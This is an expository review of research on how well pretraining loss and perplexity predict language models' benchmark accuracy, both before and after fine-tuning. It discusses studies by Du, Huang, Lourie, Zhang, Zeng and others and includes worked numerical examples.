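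Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps are often products of the metric. Under accuracy, a model's answer counts as wrong until the correct option becomes the most probable, so a steady rise in that option's probability can look like a leap. To check this, Du and colleagues scored models on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, a measure of squared error in which lower is better. The probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75), which means the models were learning to guess evenly until the loss reached that threshold.

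The value 2.2 is specific to the tokenizer and mixture of text used. Du and colleagues checked the broader pattern on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using losses and scores taken from figures in the LLaMA paper. Most of the points followed one trend, except those from early in the largest model's training. In a much smaller setting, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested when models learn to resume a sequence from earlier in their input. Larger models learned after fewer training examples, but all the models began to improve at a held-out loss of about 0.065.

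### A straight line through many developers' models

The experiments above hold the training corpus fixed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, instead compared 31 public base models from different organisations, which differed in size, tokenizer, architecture and training data. They measured loss in bits per character, which plays the same role as bits per byte, on three collections: web pages, Python code from GitHub and mathematics papers. Each collection was newer than most of the models' training data. They matched each collection to similar tests, 12 in all, and gave every model the same input length.

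Across all three areas, bits per character and average score had a Pearson correlation of −0.93, and a linear fit predicted a model's average score with an average error of 3.1 points. Correlations were also strong on individual tests, at −0.95 for TriviaQA, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for HellaSwag, where most models already scored above 80 per cent. Two mixture-of-experts models also lay close to the line.

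Huang and colleagues also found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or general-knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, loss on textbooks correlated better than loss on web pages (−0.93 against −0.89). For a version of GSM8K that lets the model write a program to find the answer, loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers correlated better than loss on either alone. The strength of the relationship between loss and accuracy therefore depended on the researchers choosing text that suited the task.

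Huang and colleagues also left the Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics, because their scores were higher than their loss predicted. These models gave suspiciously high probability to the texts of GSM8K and MATH, another mathematics test, which suggests that those questions had been in their training data. The exclusion is reasonable, but it shows that a developer who trains on test-like material can raise a score without lowering the loss on ordinary text. The findings also come only from well-trained models. Huang and colleagues say that they may not hold for models in which the tested abilities have not yet emerged, as when Du's models were still guessing.

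Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried to repeat the result for code with newer models and found no clear correlation on the same three Python tests. They then built a broader set of tests covering several programming languages, collected GitHub code from after the models' training dates, and briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples in the tests' expected format. Before that training, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on one test, and afterwards it gave one. With these changes, the logarithm of the average score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose (Pearson correlation −0.956). Because the researchers changed the tests, the text and the models' training together, the result does not show which change mattered most. The empty answers do show that loss on text may not reflect whether a model produces an answer that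 a program can read.

Xuyang and colleagues correct the straight line with a logarithmic relationship, which is itself nearly straight over a short range of loss. If the logarithm of a score falls linearly with loss L, the score is a constant times e^(−γL), which is Gadre's curve for a test on which very weak models score zero. With γ = 1, this curve departs from a straight line by less than 4 per cent of the total change in score over a range of 0.3 nats, and by about 18 per cent over 1.5 nats. The choice between the curve and the line makes little difference when comparing existing models, but a large difference when predicting the score of a larger one.

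### Repeated and paraphrased training text

When developers cannot collect enough training text, they can repeat what they have or use another model to rewrite it. By 2026, researchers were studying models trained in these ways. Both methods could weaken the link between loss and accuracy. A model trained on the same page 64 times may have memorised it, and a page rewritten as questions and answers looks more like a test than the original did.

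*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports a single curve from a test of both practices. The models had 14 to 600 million parameters and started from 30 million to 30 billion tokens of the Dolma 3 corpus. Some runs repeated those tokens, and others added up to 16 paraphrases of each document in the form of questions, mathematics problems, lists of frequently asked questions or tables. The paper plots average accuracy on five tests against bits per byte on held-out Dolma 3 text. For tests on which such small models mostly guess, it plots the bits per byte of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

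The curve relating text loss to accuracy was the same for repeated and paraphrased text, both for each test and for the averages. At the same text loss, a model trained on question-and-answer paraphrases scored no better than one trained repeatedly on the original pages. This is strong evidence that repeating or rewording the training text affects accuracy only through loss. It is not evidence about the choice of corpus, because all the training and validation text came from the same one.

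### The same perplexity from different corpora

In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, each on one kind of text. They measured every version's perplexity on the same 70,000 documents, drawn equally from all seven kinds, and used one vocabulary throughout. They then tested few-shot learning, meaning how well each model learned a task from a few solved examples in its prompt.

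| Training text | Perplexity | Film-review sentiment (accuracy) | Reading comprehension (exact answers) | Headline topic (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Community forums | 171 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Comment threads | 225 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 36.2 |
| Five public collections | 226 | 69.9 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| News | 235 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
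| Encyclopedias | 549 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |

The model trained on forums had the second-lowest perplexity but learned almost nothing about using the examples. The model trained on five public collections had a much higher perplexity but answered ten times as many reading questions correctly. The contrast was even clearer among models trained on mixtures. One trained on forums and news had a perplexity of 154, almost the same as the blog model, but gave exact answers to 9.0 per cent of reading comprehension questions, compared with the blog model's 50.7 per cent. One trained on the question-and-answer site and encyclopedias had a higher perplexity, 165, and gave exact answers to 42.1 per cent.

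Matching the held-out text to the test would not have helped. The reading test uses passages from the Korean Wikipedia. The encyclopedia model had the lowest perplexity on held-out encyclopedia text, 73 against 108 for the blog model, but it got fewer than 1 per cent of the questions exactly right. It was trained on only 1.7 billion tokens and began to overfit early.

Many of these models could not make use of examples in the prompt. The news model scored 48.0 on headline topics without examples but only 14.4 with 70 examples. With the same change, a model trained on the full mixture rose from 42.8 to 59.6. Shin and colleagues found that perplexity tracked scores without examples somewhat better than scores with them. Within one training run of the full-mixture model, perplexity and few-shot scores improved together, as they did for Du's checkpoints.

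The table as a whole is weaker evidence against perplexity than its most striking rows are on their own. Across the seven models, Spearman's rho between the perplexity ranking and the score ranking is 0.68 for sentiment, 0.61 for reading comprehension and 0.07 for headlines. None of these reaches the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, which is about 0.79 for seven models. The data are consistent with a moderate relationship on the first two tests and none on the third, but it is hard to say more with so few models.

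### Comparing tests instead of models

People often assume that a given model does better on tasks whose text resembles its training data, and perplexity seems a natural measure of that resemblance. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tested this assumption with six measures: a comparison of word and word-pair frequencies, three scores based on numerical representations of meaning, and a model's perplexity on the question and on the correct answer.

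In one controlled test, similarity to the training data predicted accuracy. The task was to identify which of two web forums a post came from, one about bicycles and the other about theoretical computer science. The researchers translated the posts into several languages, and Pythia 6.9B, which trained mostly on English, did best on the English version. When they translated only part of each post, the score tended to fall as the translated share grew. The task was the same throughout, so only the text's similarity to the training data changed.

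The relationship disappeared across different tasks. Yauney and colleagues correlated the six measures with scores on multiple-choice tests from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection, for three models in five model-and-prompt settings. None of the 30 correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The correlations for the two perplexity measures ranged from −0.25 to 0.44, whereas they would be clearly negative if lower perplexity went with better scores. The six measures also gave conflicting results about which tests resemble the training data.

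Another variant of the forum task shows why. The researchers asked the model whether a post was made before or after noon, instead of which forum it came from. The text was nearly identical, so its perplexity and its similarity to the training data were too, but the model could only guess. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the words of a post, and those words contain almost no information about the time.

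This failure differs from the one Shin and colleagues found. They compared models on one test, whereas Yauney and colleagues compared tests for one model, and test difficulty varies for reasons unrelated to text. Yauney and colleagues say their results do not disprove the similarity hypothesis, since all the tests may have been similar enough to the training data that the differences didn't matter. *LMD3* (2024) reports, by contrast, that a suitable measure of how densely the training data cover a question does explain a significant part of the variation in performance. The two groups disagree about which measure to use, but both accept that perplexity on the task's text isn't enough.

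### Six shapes, and what an average does to them

Gadre's table already suggested that single tests behave less regularly than their average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same data and examined all 46 tests one at a time. They sorted the curves of accuracy against loss into six shapes:

- **Predictable:** accuracy rises steadily and close to a straight line once the loss has been transformed, for example by an exponential.
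- **Inverse:** accuracy falls as loss falls.
- **Nonmonotonic:** accuracy rises and then falls, or the reverse.
- **Noisy:** accuracy improves, but the points scatter widely around the trend.
- **Trendless:** accuracy shows no relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** accuracy stays flat, then rises steeply and levels off, in an S-shaped curve.

Only 18 of the 46 tests were predictable. The others came from collections that researchers use routinely.

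Accuracy averaged over many tests can look regular even when accuracy on most of the individual tests does not. In the invented example below, each row is a test, and the columns give accuracy for three models trained on the same corpus.

| Test | Loss 3.0 | Loss 2.7 | Loss 2.4 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 52% | predictable |
| B | 35% | 50% | 45% | nonmonotonic |
| C | 50% | 46% | 43% | inverse |
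| D | 25% | 25% | 45% | breakthrough |
| Average | 35.0% | 40.3% | 46.3% | predictable |

The average rises by about 5 points and then 6, much as Gadre's law predicts. The late jump on test D makes up for the fall on test B, and the rise on test A outweighs the fall on test C. Averaging also reduces random error. If 17 tests have independent errors of equal size, the error of their average is about a quarter as large as that of each test. So the law can predict averages accurately and still fail on single tests, as Gadre's table shows. The average is useful to someone who wants a generally capable model, but it would mislead someone who needs the ability that test C measures, because the models with better averages are worse at that task.

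Some of the six shapes may be parts of one curve. If Du and colleagues had tested only models with a loss above 2.2, MMLU would have looked trendless. With models on both sides of 2.2 it looks like a breakthrough, and with only models below 2.2 it would probably have looked predictable. Gadre's models stopped at 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the 28 irregular tests might become regular with better models. This would not explain inverse scaling, and a developer with only small models still cannot tell which trendless tests will start to improve.

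### How the validation text can reverse a comparison

Lourie and colleagues also varied the held-out text. They plotted the accuracy of Gadre's models trained on C4 and on RedPajama against loss on C4 text, and then against loss on Paloma's 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the curves for the two training corpora coincided when plotted against C4 loss. They separated when plotted against code loss, and C4 seemed to be the far better training corpus. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama seemed better when accuracy was plotted against C4 loss, but C4 seemed better when it was plotted against code loss.

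The models and their answers had not changed, so the new validation text only moves each point horizontally. Another invented example shows this, with small models that are as accurate as one another and large models that are too.

| Model | Training corpus | Accuracy | Loss on C4 text | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | C4 | 30% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Large | C4 | 36% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Small | RedPajama | 30% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
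| Large | RedPajama | 36% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

A developer with a fixed budget would get the same accuracy from C4 or RedPajama, but comparing models by loss can make either corpus look better. The large RedPajama model has a loss of 2.9 on C4 text and scores 36 per cent, while the line through the C4 models gives 33 per cent at that loss, which makes RedPajama look better. The large C4 model has a loss of 3.8 on code and scores 36 per cent, while the small RedPajama model has a loss of 2.0 on code but scores only 30 per cent, which makes C4 look better.

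In the real data, the likely cause is that C4 excludes pages containing curly brackets. A model trained on C4 therefore has a higher loss on code than its general ability would suggest, which moves every C4 point far to the right when code loss is on the horizontal axis. Curves that relate loss on one text to loss on another shift in the same way. For a developer, the safest comparison plots accuracy against training compute. If the compute is unknown, the horizontal axis should show loss on text that resembles the task, and the comparison should hold up with a second, different text.

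### One test, two experiments

The curve relating loss to accuracy can change even when the test, the training corpora and the validation text stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of *DataDecide*, which trained models on some of the same corpora and used ten of the same tests. They measured the loss of 200 *DataDecide* checkpoints on C4 text so that both sets of models could be plotted on the same horizontal axis. The checkpoints covered five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five corpora and eight stages of training.

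Three tests behaved differently in the two experiments. Accuracy on MMLU rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and scatter. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, was nonmonotonic in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*. Accuracy on BoolQ showed no trend among the *DataDecide* models but a visible one among Gadre's, whose losses covered a wider range.

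The experiments differed in architecture, prompts, number of worked examples and how they presented the answer choices. For CommonsenseQA, Gadre's evaluation software offered fewer answer options, which raises the score for guessing. An early version of that software also marked wrong answers as correct on SIQA, a test of social reasoning, so Lourie and colleagues dropped SIQA from their analysis. Such details may explain some of the irregular shapes among the 46 tests. A researcher who finds no relationship between loss and accuracy should check the test for problems before concluding that loss is a poor predictor.

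Lourie and colleagues conclude that developers must verify a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it. They also allow that better measurement and fitting might remove some of the irregularities, as better methods did for neural network training, which was once notoriously unreliable.

### How far the two sides conflict

Gadre and colleagues predicted averages well but reported large errors on single tests, a weakness that Lourie's count of 18 predictable tests out of 46 extends. Du and colleagues found close relationships on single tests, but they used one corpus, one architecture and one set of prompts, and their losses covered a wide range because they tested models from early in training to the end. Their correlations are also easier to achieve than Gadre's predictions. A rho of −0.996 on HellaSwag requires only that scores rise consistently as loss falls, whereas predicting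 the score of a model trained with 20 times more compute requires knowing the exact shape of the rise, which may not be clear from the smallest models.

Huang's results, in which one line fit 31 models trained on different corpora, conflict with Shin's, in which accuracy depended almost entirely on the corpus. This may be because the developers of Huang's models wanted general capability, so they all trained on broad mixtures of web text, often with code and academic papers added. Shin's models each trained on a single kind of text, such as forums, which few developers would do. The two corpora that Lourie and colleagues compared lie in between. Models trained on C4 and RedPajama had the same curve on HellaSwag with suitable validation text, but different curves on CoQA. The relation between loss and accuracy therefore seems to hold across corpora when both are broad and the validation text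 suits the test, but there are enough exceptions that a developer choosing between corpora should still test the candidates.

Huang's models also differed greatly in strength, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Even with a correlation of −0.93, the predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, which is more than the gap between many pairs of models that a developer would seriously consider. As in speech recognition, choosing between models of similar strength is harder.

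Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test that harder case in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained eight 150-million-parameter models on the same 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the efficient amount for that size, so training repeated the text many times. The models differed only in how the researchers varied the text to slow memorisation. They replaced some input tokens with random ones, had the model read half of the passages from right to left, or trained it to predict a token up to five places ahead. The table gives each model's loss on held-out text and its average accuracy on five tests.

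| Variation during training | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (5%), right to left and further ahead | 3.792 | 42.9% |
| Right to left and further ahead | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| Random tokens (15%) | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Further ahead | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| Random tokens (15%) and right to left | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| Random tokens (15%) and further ahead | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Right to left | 3.910 | 42.5% |
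| None | 4.000 | 41.0% |

The model with the highest loss was the least accurate, and the model with the lowest loss was the second most accurate. But the most accurate model had only the fourth-lowest loss, and a model with the second-highest loss tied for third in accuracy. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.59, or 0.38 without the plain baseline. With eight models, rho must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

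Much of the accuracy ranking is probably noise. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the spread in the averages comes from COPA, which has two options per question and on which the models scored between 50 and 60 per cent. Without COPA, the averages lie between 38.4 and 39.7 per cent, and the most accurate model changes to the one trained with 15 per cent random tokens. Chen and colleagues treat loss as their main measure at this size and accuracy only as supporting evidence.

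The eight losses span 0.21 nats. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also trained models on limited text, but its models differed in size by a factor of more than 40 and in the amount of fresh text by a factor of 1,000. They therefore varied far more in strength, enough for a curve to be visible despite the same kind of noise.

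## What perplexity says about a model after fine-tuning

A developer who measures a model's perplexity and then fine-tunes it will deploy different weights from the ones they measured. To build a medical question-answering system, for example, they might take a base model, train it further on solved medical questions and deploy the result. They need to know how well the model will perform after that training.

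A model's performance after fine-tuning depends on how well the base model performs and how much it improves with training. Suppose base model A answers 45 per cent of medical questions correctly and base model B answers 40 per cent. If training on the same 10,000 examples adds 13 points to A's score and 22 to B's, B finishes ahead, by 62 per cent to 58. A developer relying on a proxy such as perplexity could therefore choose the wrong model to fine-tune, even if the proxy ranked the base models correctly.

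*Scale Efficiently* (Tay et al., 2021) studied how transformers scale in both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie et al., 2022) found that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on downstream tasks, especially when the loss was close to its lowest attainable value. Larger models did better than smaller ones with equal loss, and models tended to keep improving on the tasks after their loss had stopped falling. Even models with the same architecture and loss could differ. Liu and colleagues concluded that many settings of a model's weights reach the same loss, and that ordinary training tends to find settings that transfer well.

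### Why instruction tuning raises perplexity

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, and it turns a base model into an assistant. It usually raises task scores, but it also tends to raise perplexity on general text. If p is the true distribution of the next token in some kind of text and q is the model's prediction, then

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the mismatch between the model's probabilities q and the true ones p. Pretraining moves q towards the distribution of web text, and instruction tuning then moves it towards that of helpful responses, which increases the mismatch with web text.

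Instruction tuning can make a model better at answering questions but worse at predicting forum posts. On the web, people who ask a question in a forum post often go on to add more detail. After the question mark, a base model might give more detail a probability of 0.5 and an immediate answer 0.1, while an instruction-tuned model might give them 0.1 and 0.8. If the poster does add detail, instruction tuning raises the loss at that point from 0.69 to 2.30 nats. If the text is a test question that calls for an answer, it lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.22 nats.

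A fine-tuned model's perplexity can stop predicting its abilities. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie et al., 2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters. The models then went through further pretraining on mathematical text, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems and, in many cases, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Across these post-trained models, the Pearson correlations between perplexity on held-out text and accuracy were close to zero on tests of mathematics, code, logic, tables and commonsense.

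Because Qi and colleagues measured perplexity after post-training, their result doesn't show whether a base model's perplexity predicts how well it will do once fine-tuned. They found that scores from a reward model, a separate model that grades answers, were a better guide, correlating with accuracy at about 0.62 to 0.84 on most of the tests. But the models in that comparison all came from one base model, so no measurement of the base could have distinguished them. The reward model also has to grade answers to the test questions, 16 per question here, which takes more computation than measuring perplexity.

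### The same preparation for every model

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports the largest test of perplexity as a predictor of fine-tuned performance. The study evaluated 61 public models, 37 base and 24 instruction-tuned, on 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, commonsense, general and scientific questions, mathematics and medicine. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GPT-2, Pythia and Yi families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters.

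The researchers first tested the models as released. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's own training examples before testing it. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models. Each fine-tuning run made five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, and the researchers kept the version that did best on separate validation examples. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

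The perplexity data consisted of 3,366 Wikipedia articles, 6,001 StackExchange questions and 44,384 arXiv abstracts, all from 2025. Every model was older than that, so none could have seen the text in pretraining. Perplexity was measured in bits per byte, and each collection served as another benchmark with its own training split.

The table gives the average Kendall's tau between rankings.

| Rankings compared | Models as released | Models fine-tuned on each benchmark |
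|---|---|---|
| One task and another task | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| One text collection and another | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| A text collection and a task | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average over the texts and average over the tasks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

A tau of 0.48 means perplexity orders about 74 per cent of model pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.74 means about 87 per cent. After fine-tuning, the ranking of models by perplexity agreed with their ranking on a task about as well as their ranking on another task did.

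The second column of the third row uses perplexity measured after fine-tuning, so that row does not describe a forecast. A developer choosing a base model wants to predict fine-tuned scores from perplexity measured beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues tested that separately. The average tau was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. They attribute the gap to instruction tuning, which improves the benchmark scores but worsens perplexity, by amounts that differ from model to model.

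They attribute the weak agreement among the released models to differences in training data. Developers use different and often secret mixtures, and some contain far more material resembling a given benchmark. Suppose two models would each reach 70 per cent on a benchmark after training on its examples. One scores 66 per cent on release because its training data already included thousands of similar questions, while the other scores 50. Fine-tuning both models on the benchmark's examples removes this 16-point gap by giving them the same preparation. On this account, perplexity tracked the models' potential, and the released scores were a distorted measure of it.

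The results are consistent with this. Rankings on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, had an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure exposure directly, and fine-tuning also teaches every model the answer format that each benchmark requires. The code models that gave empty answers until Xuyang and colleagues briefly trained them had this kind of problem. Either cause would raise the agreement, and the distinction matters little to a developer who will fine-tune anyway.

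Some of the agreement may come from how Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks. They dropped five on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning. They dropped a sixth because its ranking of the released models conflicted with the rankings from nearly all the others, a conflict they attribute to an unusual prompt. Only two of the 24 require the model to write out an answer instead of choosing among options.

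They also excluded Gemma models from the perplexity comparisons because the evaluation software had given them absurd scores. The main text lists four excluded models, but the appendix lists eight, which is every Gemma model in the study. On Wikipedia, the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 18.7 bits per byte, while a Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 1.07. Guessing every byte at random would score 8. Gemma models predict badly unless every input begins with a special marker. The software cuts long documents into windows, and the later windows lacked that marker.

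### Fifty models of the same size

Zeng and colleagues found the opposite in 50 equal-sized models, each trained on about 100 billion tokens. The model with lower perplexity before fine-tuning performed better afterwards in only 33 to 38 per cent of pairs.

The 50 models differed in learning rate, data mixture and filtering, and training objective, which is the prediction a model learns to make. Half learned wholly or partly through span corruption, in which the model reconstructs short stretches of deleted text. Others learned only to predict the next token. All 50 were scored by ordinary perplexity, which tests next-token prediction and so favours the models trained on it.

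The paper's appendix compares five models trained only on span corruption with five trained only on next-token prediction, using the same data and the same five learning rates. The next-token model had lower perplexity in all 25 pairings between the two groups, but after fine-tuning on commonsense tasks, the span-corruption model scored higher in 21 of them.

The objective is only part of the explanation. The five span-corruption models differ only in learning rate, yet their ranking by perplexity is the exact reverse of their ranking by fine-tuned commonsense score. The model with the highest learning rate had the worst perplexity and the best score.

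A proxy that is wrong this consistently still contains information, and the table shows how often each rule picked the better model.

| Rule for choosing between two models | Commonsense | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Higher perplexity | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| Lower perplexity on deleted spans | 70% | 62% | 61% |
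| Higher few-shot score, with retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

The second row is 100 minus the first. It nearly matches the third, probably because both rules tend to pick models that trained on span corruption. The second row's rule is unsuitable for general use because it would fail for a set of models that all learned to predict the next token.

The few-shot score, which is measured by showing the untuned model five solved examples and then asking it questions, each with a retrieved document, did best overall. Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on all of their proxies together, which was right for 73 to 75 per cent of the pairs of models it had not seen. For the few-shot score and the classifier, accuracy rose from near chance when two models were almost equal to about 90 per cent when they were furthest apart. For ordinary perplexity, accuracy fell as the gap widened,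 so its errors were not just on pairs of nearly equal models.

### Whether the range of models explains the difference

Zhang and colleagues' models span a much wider range of pretraining computation than Zeng's, which all used about the same amount. For the models whose training-token counts are public, Zhang and colleagues list values from 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations for the smallest Pythia to 7.2 × 10²³ for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a factor of more than 5,700.

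A wide range makes a high correlation easy to obtain, as the section on correlation measures showed, and the range probably accounts for much of the correlation here. Zhang and colleagues derived a single score per model to explain as much as possible of the variance in results across all models and benchmarks. The score explained 70 per cent of the variance for the models as released and 86 per cent after fine-tuning, and it rose with pretraining computation. The models that did best after fine-tuning were thus largely those with the most pretraining, and a similar ranking could be made from the published parameter and token counts without measuring perplexity. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well such a ranking would do, or how well perplexity does among models of equal size, so we cannot tell from their figures what perplexity adds.

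The wider range of base models may also partly explain why perplexity worked better for them than for instruction-tuned models. Excluding Gemma, the comparison had 33 base models, the smallest with 70 million parameters, but only 20 instruction-tuned models, the smallest with about half a billion. The base models included GPT-2 and Pythia, some with fewer than 200 million parameters, and neither family had an instruction-tuned version in the study. Very weak models like these are easy for any sensible proxy to rank.

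But a narrow range alone cannot produce Zeng's result. If models of one size were too similar for perplexity to separate, its accuracy would fall towards 50 per cent but not below it. For accuracy to reach 33 per cent, something must raise perplexity and fine-tuned scores together, as span corruption and high learning rates both did in Zeng's set. The two studies therefore differ both because Zhang's wide range increases the agreement between perplexity and fine-tuned scores and because Zeng's choice of training methods makes it negative.

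Most developers choose between models of similar size that share a next-token objective but were trained on different data. Zeng's collection includes 15 models trained only on next-token prediction, with various learning rates, data mixtures and filters, but the main results combine them with the other models.

### When lower loss gives a worse fine-tuned model

Weight decay offers a cleaner test, because it changes one setting and leaves the objective, data and size alone. At each training step, the optimizer first adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and then subtracts a small fraction of the value that each weight had before the step:

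new weight = adjusted weight − (learning rate × weight decay × weight before the step)

With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the decay at each step subtracts 0.004 per cent of each weight's value. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained five groups of models with different weight decay values, then fine-tuned them on six datasets of worked reasoning in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. They use "plasticity" to mean a model's ability to learn from further training.

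| Model design and size | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best fine-tuned results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best one after fine-tuning. The clearest case is the last group, where weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064, or perplexities of 13.58, 13.75 and 14.98. After fine-tuning, the models with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the one with 0.1. Testing the base models on tasks would not have helped either, since their average accuracy on five commonsense and science tests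 was 61, 60 and 56 per cent, which ranked them in the same order as the loss did.

Within the groups, lower loss still tended to go with better fine-tuned results, but each group had at most ten models, and in one stability check dropping a single model could reverse the sign of the correlation. In the last group, Han and colleagues trained every run except the one with a weight decay of 0.1, which came from an earlier project, so an unrecorded difference between the runs could have contributed to that group's results. They also expect that for very large models or very long training, a much lower loss may help more than plasticity.

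Stronger weight decay might help fine-tuning for three reasons. With it, the models' internal representations separated positive from negative film reviews, and one news topic from another, more cleanly. Some of the matrices that control attention became simpler. The gap between training loss and validation loss also shrank, so the models fitted the details of their training text less closely. All three changes accompany better fine-tuning, but the experiments do not show that any of them causes it.

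Longer pretraining can have the opposite effect to weight decay, lowering the loss while making a model less able to adapt. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this catastrophic overtraining and report it for pretrained models of several sizes and architectures. Beyond some point, more pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so the same fine-tuning does more damage to what it had learned. According to their theoretical analysis, the effect is worst when the fine-tuning task is unlike the pretraining task, and may then be unavoidable even with regularization, which restrains changes to the weights. They leave open how the choice of optimizer affects the severity, and Han's weight-decay results bear directly on that question.

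Qi and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 to 320 billion tokens, then gave each the same further pretraining and fine-tuning in mathematics. The table shows the models' accuracy on general tests before this mathematics training and on mathematics after it, scored on the majority answer from 16 attempts.

| Pretraining tokens | General tests, base model | Mathematics, after fine-tuning |
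|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 46.4% | 8% |
| 80 billion | 51.9% | 15% |
| 320 billion | 52.5% | 17% |

Increasing pretraining from 80 to 320 billion tokens improved results by about half a point on the first measure and two points on the second. Several of the fine-tuned models' scores on tests outside mathematics fell once pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens.

Qi and colleagues also object to studies, including Springer's, that use checkpoints from the middle of a long run in place of models trained for less time. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle misses that stage. They compared a model trained to completion on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion. The two scored almost the same on the general tests, 49.4 and 49.1 per cent. After identical fine-tuning, the complete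 model solved 18.0 per cent of the easiest problems in a mathematics test at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 9.4 per cent for the checkpoint.

That handicap affects the models with less training, so it would tend to hide catastrophic overtraining. An early checkpoint that beats the finished model after fine-tuning does so despite the handicap. For a developer choosing among checkpoints, though, the comparison shows that two models can look equal before fine-tuning and differ by a factor of two after it.

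Sagawa and Kojima found the same plateau in chemical models trained to fill in missing symbols in written formulas of molecules. When they fine-tuned checkpoints from a single pretraining run, performance levelled off before the end of the first of four passes through the data, while the pretraining loss kept falling. Increasing the training data from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens usually helped, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank or performance fell.

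Unfamiliar text cannot explain this plateau, because the loss on the test molecules also fell throughout. The models kept getting better at completing the formulas of those molecules without getting better at predicting their properties. Liu and colleagues had proposed the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change, as a better guide to transfer. Sagawa and Kojima tried it too, but it fell steadily along with the loss and so did not reveal the plateau either. They recommend fine-tuning candidate checkpoints from time to time on a small set of examples from the target task.

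### When the fine-tuning data do most of the work

*Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (Isik, Ponomareva et al., 2024) studies base models fine-tuned for translation. How much a model gained from pretraining depended on how much translation data it was fine-tuned on, how quality was measured, and how well the pretraining data suited the task. For example, a corpus of both English and French prepares a model better for translating between them than a corpus of English alone.

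They warn developers against using cross-entropy instead of translation scores such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, to decide which pretraining data are relevant or how much to use. Pretraining brought little or no improvement when the translation dataset was already large enough, so there was almost nothing for a proxy for pretraining quality to predict.

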